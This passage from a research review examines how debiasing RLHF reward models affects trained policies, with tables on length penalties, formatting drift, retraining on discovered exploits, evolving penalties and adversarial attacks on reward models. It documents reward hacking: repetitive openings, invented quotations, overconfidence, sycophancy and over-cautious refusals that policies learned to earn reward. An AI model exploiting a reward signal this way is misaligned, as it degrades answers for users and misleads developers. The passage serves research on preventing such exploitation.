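A reward model that is edited after training can be compared with the original without any difference in training data. Shinoda and colleagues edit reward models this way with a method called CIRM. They look for neurons whose activity tracks a response's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or overlap with the prompt, and fix each neuron's activity at its median.

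They applied it to two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX. They used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained a Llama and a Gemma policy on these pairs with DPO. They also tested a simple length penalty and Huang and colleagues' calibration. The table averages the results over the four combinations of policy and reward model. GPT-4 Turbo was the AlpacaEval judge.

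| Repair | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 53.3% | 7.79 | 2,068 |
| Length penalty | 52.8% | 47.9% | 7.72 | 1,616 |
| Calibration | 50.9% | 50.4% | 7.71 | 1,807 |
| CIRM | 49.6% | 54.6% | 7.80 | 2,052 |

The ranking of the three debiasing methods depends on whether the win rate is controlled for length. The length penalty, the crudest of the three, had the highest length-controlled win rate in all four combinations but the lowest plain win rate in three of them. CIRM had the highest plain win rate and barely shortened the answers.

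Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.2 to 5.3 points. Huang and colleagues found larger gains of 7 to 9.5 points with similar policies, but their reward models had a severe length bias, which left more to correct.

CIRM's gains with FsfairX may have little to do with debiasing. FsfairX preferred the longer response in 63.2% of pairs before the edit and 63.4% after it, and its preference for bold type and exclamation marks rose slightly. Yet the length-controlled win rate increased by 1.7 points for the Llama policy and 2.4 for the Gemma policy. Gains of this size can evidently occur without any reduction in the targeted biases, so similar gains elsewhere are weak evidence that debiasing worked.

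In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the final layer of the reward model. They learn separate corrections for attributes such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, then apply only those for attributes that affect the scores on a new data set. They edited one reward model, trained two policies against it with GRPO, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
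|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before GRPO) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before GRPO) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made both policies wordier and more sycophantic, and the edited one largely prevented this. Quality rose for Qwen and stayed the same for Llama, so only the Qwen result shows that debiasing led to better answers, though both results are useful to a developer.

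The judge came from a different model family than the policies and the reward model, and the experiment is one of the few that covers two families of policies. However, its only reward model was a favorable choice, since it improved the most on two of three benchmarks among the five that Liu and colleagues edited. The figures also measure verbosity and sycophancy, which the method can correct, so they don't rule out drift in other attributes.

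### A survey of thirty methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning and sorted them by the evidence for their effect on the policy.

- Five show true reward falling in at least one setting.
- Twelve report gains but don't track a stated set of untargeted features.
- Thirteen don't measure the repair's effect on the quality of a policy's responses, or don't separate it from other changes.

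The five unfavorable cases are not equally strong. Two rest on Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-64 tests of calibration and the length probe, and two rest on the length-balancing results from *A Long Way to Go* and from Bu and colleagues. The fifth is a 2024 version of DPO with a length penalty. At one setting, two strengths of the penalty lowered its win rate on summaries of Reddit posts from about 56% to 45% and 44%. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is statistically significant, but the method's developers described it as not significant. Results at other settings changed little.

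Five out of 30 is not a failure rate, because most of these works also contain favorable results and researchers may not publish repairs that failed completely. Where a study gives no uncertainty, Lamparth and colleagues classify the result only by the direction of the change, so a small effect could have ended up in either group by chance.

The twelve favorable works include the product of experts, ODIN, RRM, causal reward models, FiMi-RM, Kim and colleagues' method, and CROME, which raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% in three rounds of DPO. The twelve works' gains could be clean successes or could come with drift in another feature. They could also involve harmful bias substitution if the judge missed a loss of quality. Several of the twelve report the length of the policy's answers, and the CROME study also reports refusals. None of the 30 works measures how confident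 the optimized policy sounds, although this changed in Lamparth and colleagues' own length-penalty run, which the next section describes.

Some methods from 2026 were not tested by training a policy. He and colleagues test their repairs only on reward-model benchmarks. Lu and colleagues reward answers from which a decoder can reconstruct the prompt, but they did not test this method beyond best-of-8 selection. Their reward model gained 3.6 points on RewardBench, but its selections raised the length-controlled win rate only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the plain win rate stayed at 41.0%. They also warn that the method may do worse on safety, because a refusal can look off-topic. Reinforcement learning could make this problem worse, so this method in particular needs a training run.

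Lamparth and colleagues describe a third method, which gives some preference pairs more weight than others. They did not train a policy either. The method lowered the reward model's accuracy by 44 points on easy pairs in which the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. A policy trained against this reward model might learn to refuse harmless requests.

### Judges, repeated runs and endpoints

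Much of the favorable evidence comes from length-controlled win rates, which only partly correct for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29% when researchers changed only how long they told it to make its answers. Gains of a few points that coincide with shorter answers, such as those for calibration, could therefore come from the measure. The gains of RRM and of Kim and colleagues' method are too large to explain this way.

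Judges may also share other biases with the reward model, as Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge about their own evaluation. Human raters would be a partial check, but only the product-of-experts and ODIN results above include human ratings, and the ODIN study asked its raters to consider brevity.

Repeated runs would help separate real effects from chance. Sampling error on 805 prompts accounts only for the choice of prompts, but two training runs with identical settings can also produce different results. Bu and colleagues' gain for ALBM, for instance, comes from one run. Most methods also have results for only one family of policies, although the insufficiency theorem shows that the same repair can help one reference policy and harm another. The different outcomes for Qwen and Llama in Liu and colleagues' experiment are a mild example.

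In Shinoda and colleagues' DPO runs, the reward model scored five responses from the starting policy and none that the policy wrote after training began. The policy therefore could not discover a new exploit and receive more reward for it. These runs test a limited amount of optimization, closer to best-of-5 than to PPO or GRPO, where the reward model keeps scoring the policy's latest responses.

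Even the reinforcement learning results mostly describe the end of a run. Chen and colleagues evaluated up to three checkpoints per run, two of them at steps 500 and 702, and Liu and colleagues report only the policies before and after GRPO. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the reward-model edit that looked best after 30 steps was the worst by step 200. A policy trained with a debiased reward model may therefore lead at one checkpoint but already be past its peak, or fall behind with more training. To find out whether debiasing delays overoptimization, researchers would have to measure policy quality repeatedly during training with each reward model, and continue until at least one policy gets worse.

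## Training runs in which policies drift to untargeted features

Most training runs with debiased rewards track only quality and length, so they can't show whether the policy has started exploiting another bias. The most thorough exception is a length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which the policy's answers became shorter, more confident and less accurate. A few related runs help explain how such drift arises, although most use an explicit penalty or a deliberately biased reward model instead of a debiased one.

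### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The policy's reward was

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y)/100,

where r is the score from the Skywork Llama 8B reward model, which they also used in their best-of-64 tests. They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, so the strongest penalty subtracted eight points for every 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds. A run lasted 600 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.02, four responses per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens per response.

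They then tested all 12 policies and the starting model. To measure stated confidence, they asked 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, and had the policy state the probability that each of its answers was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer matched the reference. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check general ability. To measure sycophancy, they challenged the policy's answers and counted how often it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

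The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in parentheses. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The row below calibration error gives the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
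| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Correct answer has higher confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
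| Correct answers given up | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

At λ = 8, the changes in the first five rows are statistically significant, but those in MMLU accuracy and sycophancy are not. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the shift, not reinforcement learning in general. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution because an untargeted feature drifted and quality fell.

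Overconfidence increased mainly because accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with lower accuracy accounting for 0.15 of the increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. Rescaling the stated probabilities could lower average confidence, but it would not restore the lost accuracy or make the probabilities better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

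The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. Sampling error on 1,000 questions is only about three percentage points either way, but the interval at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the four seeds must have produced quite different policies. One or two bad runs could account for much of the average drop. The runs were also small. If each update used the responses to a single prompt, as the batch settings suggest, a run covered only about 600 prompts.

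### A penalty larger than the bias

The reward model had little length bias to remove in this experiment. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers only from 192 to 204 tokens, although the 256-token limit also left little room for growth. The reward model also favored longer answers only slightly in the best-of-64 tests.

The middle setting is the closest to an ordinary repair, since it returned answers to about their original length. Confidence and accuracy moved in the same directions there as at λ = 8, but the changes could be due to chance. Lamparth and colleagues think the effect is real and that four seeds were too few to detect it. The harm is clear only at λ = 8, where the penalty made answers much shorter than they were originally. The results are therefore stronger evidence that rewarding brevity causes harm than that removing a preference for long answers does.

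A length penalty also differs from a retrained reward model because it lowers the score as much for a useful sentence as for padding of the same length, and it leaves the rest of the reward model's scoring unchanged, including its lower scores for hedges. Retraining might teach a reward model to distinguish useful length from padding, but it can also change how the model scores untargeted features. The result therefore applies most directly to explicit penalties and to corrections that subtract a length term from the score. For retrained reward models, the closest evidence is the simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which cutting the reward for formatting led to longer answers and lower gold reward.

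### The hedging explanation and its gaps

Lamparth and colleagues propose a two-part mechanism for the loss of hedging. A length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, because hedges add words and language models tend to write more when they are unsure. Reward models also give hedges lower scores, so no part of the reward discourages the policy from dropping them.

By the covariance rule, confidence can rise without the second part if the policy's more confident responses tend to be shorter. The reward model already penalized hedges in the runs with λ = 0, and stated confidence did not increase in those runs.

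Neither part was tested directly. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how much the reward for the optimized policy's responses depended on their confidence. They suggest regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence, within prompts and with length held fixed. Counting hedges in the trained policies' answers would be another simple check. They measured confidence as a number attached to a trivia answer, whereas the penalty acted on ordinary prose. They make a similar distinction when they compare their runs with an earlier report that RLHF makes a model's tone more assertive.

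The loss of accuracy and the rise in confidence may have different causes. A policy that learns to be brief may stop working through what it knows before answering. Brevity alone would then reduce accuracy, and the change in confidence would be a side effect. MMLU would not reveal the missing reasoning, because its answers are single letters. The label "harmful bias substitution" would still apply, since the taxonomy is based on which averages changed, not why. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by having the penalized policies reason at length before answering and checking whether accuracy recovers.

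An increase in refusals is another possible cause, since Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals. They consider it unlikely, partly because the judge compared answers with references and did not rely on the reward model's standard of quality. But such a judge would also mark a refusal wrong, so this is weak evidence against an increase. The confidence figures are better evidence, because a policy that often declined to answer would be unlikely to state an average confidence of 84%.

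All 12 runs used the same policy, reward model and prompts, and one judge graded the answers used to measure accuracy and calibration. The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can cause this kind of drift. How often it does so with other models is unknown.

### Refusals in another run

Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Miao and colleagues re-tested the PPO length penalty from *A Long Way to Go* with a different reward model, on three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B). The policies' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still fell late in training. The remaining exploit was over-cautious refusal, which the penalty did not target.

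The late decline is the firmer of the two results because it shows that a length penalty did not prevent overoptimization. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty. In their work on InfoRM, they list overly cautious responses among the usual results of overoptimizing an ordinary reward model. The refusals may therefore be an existing exploit that the penalty failed to stop rather than one it created.

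A length penalty can cause both the greater confidence in one run and the greater caution in the other, because dropping hedges and refusing to answer both shorten the response. Suppose a plain answer takes 120 tokens, the same answer with hedges takes 160, and a refusal takes 30. At λ = 8, the penalties are 9.6, 12.8 and 2.4 points, so the hedged answer is penalized 3.2 points more than the plain one and the refusal 7.2 points less.

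The outcome depends on how the reward model scores refusals. If it scores them more than 7.2 points below plain answers, plain answers still earn the highest reward and the policy mainly stops hedging. If the gap is smaller, refusals now earn the most. A reward model trained partly on harmlessness comparisons may score some refusals highly, and a policy that sees many sensitive prompts has more chances to produce such refusals and be rewarded for them.

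The two studies also measured different things. Lamparth and colleagues measured confidence but not refusals, and by their account the re-test did the reverse. A policy could refuse more questions and sound surer about those it answers, so a test for one kind of drift may miss the other.

### A hundred pairs that favor lists

Formatting bias is hard to keep out of a reward model, even after developers remove it from the training data. In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues added pairs favoring lists to their filtered preference data. A share of 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, was enough to make the reward model prefer the list version 71.5% of the time. The same share of pairs favoring bold type raised the preference for bold only from 57.5% to 61%, and a share of 0.35% raised it to 66%.

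Zhang and colleagues then optimized policies against these reward models. The table shows the share of responses with each kind of formatting before and after optimization against a reward model biased toward both kinds. Best-of-n started from Llama-3-8B-it, a finished chat model that already formats heavily. The other three methods started from a version of Llama 3 that had only supervised fine-tuning. Offline DPO samples all its responses from the starting policy, while iterative DPO repeatedly samples new ones from the current policy.

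| Method | Bold, before → after | Lists, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n = 256 | 42.8% → 51.9% | 57.1% → 64.4% |
| Offline DPO | 0.4% → 4.2% | 27.0% → 44.8% |
| PPO | 0.4% → 22.7% | 27.0% → 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.4% → 26.9% | 27.0% → 55.6% |

Zhang and colleagues measured links and emojis only in data sets and in the preferences of reward models and judges, so there are no corresponding rates for them.

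The large differences for bold type fit the covariance rule. When only 0.4% of responses use bold, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.004, so the reward at first creates almost no pressure toward bold. PPO and iterative DPO keep sampling from the changing policy, and the pressure grows as bold becomes more common. Offline DPO does not train on those later responses. The number of training pairs mattered less, since one round of iterative DPO on 20,000 pairs produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on 60,000.

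The result is less clear-cut than the headline figure of "less than 1%" suggests. The reward model in the table was trained with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, or 2.1% in total. Zhang and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with 0.35% bold pairs or 0.7% list pairs, and report that online training amplified the patterns in general. But none of the PPO or iterative DPO runs used the filtered reward model as a control, so the runs don't show how much formatting the added pairs caused.

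Two published models suggest that ordinary preference data can have the same effect. Both were trained from the same fine-tuned model, against reward models that had more training data and no deliberately added pairs. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy that Zhang and colleagues trained from this fine-tuned model. The one trained with PPO used bold in only 7.9% of its answers but lists in 57.4%.

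The length-controlled win rate, the usual measure of answer quality, also rose from 10.2% to 21.4% with offline DPO, 28.8% with PPO and 33.1% with iterative DPO. However, some of this gain may come from formatting, because GPT-4 is the judge on this benchmark. In direct tests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of a response 89.5% of the time and the list version about 76% of the time. On school math problems, where formatting can't influence the grade, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO but fell to 73.6% with PPO.

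### A neutral reward model and more lists

The filtered reward model, the closest to a debiased one in this experiment, showed almost no preference between a response with a list and the same response without one. Yet when Zhang and colleagues used it for best-of-n or offline DPO, starting from Llama-3-8B-it, the share of answers with lists went up.

The policy probably uses more lists because they tend to come with other things the reward model does favor, such as more content or better organization. A test with matched pairs holds everything else fixed, so it can't detect this indirect effect. Whether the effect is harmful depends on what the lists come with. More lists would be no problem if the answers really were better organized.

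In a second experiment, on data that still contained formatting, Zhang and colleagues also found that debiasing by deleting formatted responses discarded 57% of the comparisons. The reward model's accuracy on the chat, safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench fell by four to eight points.

They therefore adapted ODIN's two-headed design from length to formatting. Many training batches contain no bold type, and a correlation with a feature that never appears is undefined, so they grouped the comparisons by whether the responses contained the pattern and skipped the correlation term when none did. The reward model's preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But they used the debiased reward model only to rank existing language models. They did not train a policy against it, which would have shown whether formatting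 stops spreading when the reward model is both neutral and accurate.

### Length and sycophancy

Length and sycophancy are connected in reward models, but the direction of the connection is unclear. Beigi and colleagues (2026), whose work Lamparth and colleagues summarize, trained policies to exploit one of the two and found that the other increased as well. Responses that exploited length and responses that exploited sycophancy had nearly identical internal representations in the reward model, and a detector trained on one kind of exploit could also detect the other.

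These policies were trained to exploit a bias, so the experiment doesn't show drift caused by debiasing. If the connection between length and sycophancy also works in reverse, removing the reward for long answers should make a policy less sycophantic too. Editing the reward model to delete the representation the two biases share might weaken both at once.

Other evidence, including the Reddit analysis described earlier, suggests that a length penalty would make a policy more agreeable. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which training models to sound warmer increased sycophancy and cut the average response from 877 to 734 characters.

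The length-penalty runs support neither prediction. The policy gave up 58% of its correct answers under pressure when trained without a penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model was already so sycophantic that it had little room to get worse, though rates of 58% to 65% still leave some room for an increase.

The studies also measure different behaviors. The length exploit in Beigi and colleagues' study was verbosity, the Reddit analysis concerned approval of a person's conduct, and the length-penalty runs tested whether a model abandons a fact when challenged. A policy could become more flattering without giving up facts more easily, so a developer who shortens answers would need to measure both.

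### Too much correction or too little

A policy can also drift on the targeted feature itself, in a direction that depends on how strong the correction is. In *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to solve math problems. They first used PPO with an automatic correctness check. PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates the expected reward, here the probability that a solution will be correct. They then froze this critic and used its estimate as the reward for further training, with no KL penalty.

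The critic evaluated solutions well but was biased against long ones, and a policy trained on its raw estimates stopped reasoning. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the estimates had a correlation of −0.43 with length.

Li and colleagues corrected the estimates with offsets for different ranges of length. They computed the offsets separately for correct and incorrect solutions, so unlike Huang and colleagues' calibration, their correction did not have to assume that long and short solutions are equally good on average. With the corrected estimate as the reward, the policy at first did better than one trained on real correctness labels, but then lost the gain. Some dependence on length remained, and the strength of the correction determined whether length drifted up or down.

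A simple model shows why. Suppose the estimate falls by s for each extra token, and the correction adds back c·s. The remaining slope is

−(1 − c)s.

Shorter responses still earn more if c is less than 1, and longer ones do if c is greater than 1. Only c = 1 removes the incentive, and the right correction can change as the policy's responses change. These runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so even a small remaining incentive could have a large effect over many steps.

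Li and colleagues stopped the drift by giving a response a reward of 1 if its corrected estimate was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with the real correctness check on 93.4% of a calibration sample of 512 responses, and the policy trained with it matched one trained on real labels. The threshold limits the incentive to change length, because once a response passes, changing its length further earns nothing. Some incentive remains, because a change in length can still make a response just below the threshold pass.

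The same fix may be difficult to apply to a preference reward model, because Li and colleagues needed correctness labels to fit both the offsets and the threshold, and open-ended answers have no obvious standard of correctness. In their study, the feature that drifted was the one they had corrected, so it is not a case of bias substitution. It still suggests that developers should test several correction strengths and monitor length during training. Huang and colleagues' calibration similarly overcorrected in the best-of-64 tests.

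### Emojis, hedges and citations

No known training run shows a policy drifting toward emojis because its reward model was debiased. The closest evidence comes from tests on fixed pairs of responses, in which Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model called FsfairX with OffsetBias, a version retrained to remove several other biases. FsfairX preferred the response with emojis in 15% of pairs and OffsetBias in 28%, so the retrained model still usually favored the response without them. The preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. A policy trained against OffsetBias might therefore use more lists, but these figures give little reason to expect more emojis. Emojis also appear in at most 2% of the responses in the four preference data sets that Zhang and colleagues examined, so any drift would probably start slowly.

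The best-supported example of drift to an untargeted feature is hedging, but the evidence is indirect. The strongest length penalty raised stated confidence by about four percentage points, which is consistent with less hedging. No one has reported counts of hedges in those policies' answers, and no comparable run exists with a retrained or edited reward model. The 30 surveyed debiasing works did not track confidence, so hedging could have changed unnoticed in their runs.

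No known run shows drift toward citations either. OffsetBias scored responses with links higher about as often as FsfairX did, in 62% of pairs compared with 64.5%. There is some incentive to invent support, however. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit of the Skywork reward model used in their length-penalty runs. The audit found that the model gave higher scores to responses with a made-up quotation from a named official or with invented supporting details, while a strong language model preferred the responses without them. The auditors caution that an optimized policy need not learn every bias of its reward model. A length penalty would reduce the reward for such additions, so any drift toward them seems more likely after a repair that targets tone or formatting. Released assistants do fabricate citations, but without a matched training run there is no way to tell whether debiasing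 contributed.

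## Retraining the reward model on discovered exploits

When a policy exploits a reward model, developers can see from its responses what the reward model gets wrong. They can label those responses as bad, retrain the reward model on them and optimize the policy again. If the reward model had only a few flaws, a few rounds of this would remove them all. In the most direct test so far, the policy's quality again rose and then fell after one round of retraining. Studies with more rounds find that exploitation shrinks, but none has shown it stopping.

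### "Okay" and "galactic"

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks in which no program can check the answer. In clinical counseling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from people's choices between stories. Each run used a variant of GRPO for 200 steps.

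Baldo and colleagues used external benchmarks in place of gold reward. For counseling, they used MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the counselor from 1 to 6. For stories, they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, scored out of 100. In both tasks, proxy reward kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories.

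The policies had become repetitive. The share of counseling replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The repetition also spread to the policies' reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In creative writing, the share of reasoning traces mentioning the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

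A single reply that opens with "Okay" does no harm, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time can't detect that most of them open the same way. Baldo and colleagues therefore also trained a counseling policy on conversations with a simulated patient, so that the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

About half of the loss on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which covers repetitive and formulaic language. The policy's rating on that criterion fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while its rating for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

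### Fifteen thousand new pairs

For the retraining test, Baldo and colleagues used a list of exploits that a separate language model had written during an earlier counseling run. It described 20 behaviors that the reward model seemed to reward wrongly, including asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, and explaining the science behind an exercise when nobody had asked.

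They then built preference pairs from responses that the policy had written during training, with at least eight responses per prompt. The preferred response in each pair showed none of the listed behaviors and had an original score above the 75th percentile. The rejected response answered the same prompt and showed at least one. This produced about 15,000 pairs, which they added to the roughly 30,000 in the original training data. The retrained reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, about the same as the original's 78.48%.

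During optimization against the retrained model, the policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell while proxy reward kept climbing. The separate language model listed 15 exploits under the new reward model, and Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different from the first set. They conclude that a policy is likely to find other ways to exploit a corrected reward model.

The published descriptions support this only in part. At least six of the 15 closely match behaviors on the first list, and "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists under the same title, so retraining may not have fixed all the flaws it targeted. The two lists might have differed even without retraining. The runs with a simulated patient used the original reward model, yet only about half of the 13 exploits the language model listed for those runs match the first list.

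One of the new exploits looks like a result of the retraining. The policy sometimes ended a conversation with a curt fragment such as "Night." Most behaviors on the first list make a reply longer, so training on the new pairs probably made the reward model favor short replies, perhaps too strongly. How common these curt replies became is unknown.

Baldo and colleagues may also have weakened the repair by how they chose the preferred responses. These responses had to score highly under the flawed reward model, so they could contain exploits missing from the list, and retraining could then reward those exploits even more. New labels from psychologists would have avoided this problem. The test therefore shows that one repair based on a list of known exploits failed for one task and one reward model. It is weaker evidence about retraining on fresh human judgments.

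### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues propose leaving the reward model alone and penalizing exploits as they appear. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for undesirable behavior in the responses that training is reinforcing.
2. If it finds such a behavior in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a description, which becomes a new penalty. Each review adds at most one.
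3. A smaller language model, the penalty judge, checks every new response against all active penalties.
4. A penalty lapses once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The policy's reward is then

r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that y triggers).

Unlike a fixed length penalty, this can target behavior that nobody anticipated.

| Task | Reward | Peak benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Proxy reward late in training |
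|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With penalties, even the final scores were higher than the best scores without them, so stopping the ordinary run early would not have matched the method. Scores with penalties still fell slightly after their peak. The method also beat ordinary training when Baldo and colleagues used it with the retrained reward model.

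Dynalize can't prevent an exploit from appearing. Until a penalty explicitly covered replies opening with "Okay", they spread just as they had without penalties. An exploit that rarely shows up in samples of 32 responses could go unnoticed for much longer.

The method also depends on the penalty judge. The policy gains reward whenever the judge fails to detect a bad behavior, so it could learn to exploit the judge as well as the reward model. Some penalties may also be mistaken. One targets replies that invite the patient to correct the counselor's interpretation, which good counselors may do on purpose. Penalties can also overlap. Five of the 20 counseling penalties concern unrequested explanations, so a single lecturing reply may lose points several times.

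GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and graded the benchmark, so the gains could partly reflect its biases. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same conversations, and the advantage late in training was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2's biases are therefore unlikely to explain the gains, but no human rated the conversations.

### Searching for exploits with an adversarial policy

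Developers can also look for exploits before they appear in ordinary training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which trains a second policy to attack the reward model. Like CROME, Adv-RM doesn't require anyone to name the biases first.

The attacking policy looks for responses on which two reward models disagree. If r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from another one, the attacker's reward is

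r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y),

provided that r₁ is above the average for the ordinary policy's responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from responses that the second reward model scores very low. They keep only responses with far more disagreement than usual, at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

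Attacks on three leading reward models exposed a different weakness in each. One model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. According to human annotators, the attacks succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases.

To repair a reward model, researchers paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one that scored above average, and labeled the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

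With real preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a standard one. In a simulation with a gold reward model, however, peak quality was only slightly higher. Adv-RM thus mainly delays the decline in quality, and it takes about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the pairs.

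The search relies on disagreement between the two reward models, so it misses any flaw they share, such as a preference for long answers. The reward model may therefore still have had exploits when the attack failed after two rounds.

Ordinary training also tends to find milder exploits than the attacker does. In the simulation, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the length that gave the best quality. Only 1% to 3% of its responses met their strict definition of a successful attack, which requires a gold reward in roughly the bottom 5%. Many of the others were good answers with quirks such as too much formatting. A reward model could therefore pass the attack test and still reward replies for starting with "Okay" every time.

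### Four rounds of RLHF

In each round of repeated RLHF, developers collect preferences between the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize a policy again. This requires no list of exploits and no attacker. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled responses to 1,000 prompts per round. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters and the policy had 410 million, all very small by current standards. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

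The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the reference policy, and eventually turned negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every configuration.

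The gap closed fastest when each new reward model was trained on the preferences from all rounds, followed by a fixed-size sample from all rounds and then by the latest preferences alone. Using all the preferences gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, which helps by itself. But using only the latest preferences also gave much better results than the first round, with no increase in data. Labeling the current policy's responses therefore seems to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

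Resetting the policy between rounds also mattered, because retraining the reward model does not automatically fix a policy that has already exploited it. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Wolf and colleagues also ask whether theory guarantees steady progress. They call a reward model stable if retraining it on the responses of a policy optimized against it produces the same reward model. Under certain conditions, a theorem from another field guarantees that repeated retraining converges linearly to a stable reward model, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in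 the policy's responses. PPO generally violates this, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

Without that condition, repair is not guaranteed to converge, but it still may. The smaller gains in later rounds don't show whether it will. If each repair halved the gap, the first three would remove 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the original gap, so progress would appear to level off even though repair was converging at a steady rate.

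### Too few rounds or no end to the exploits

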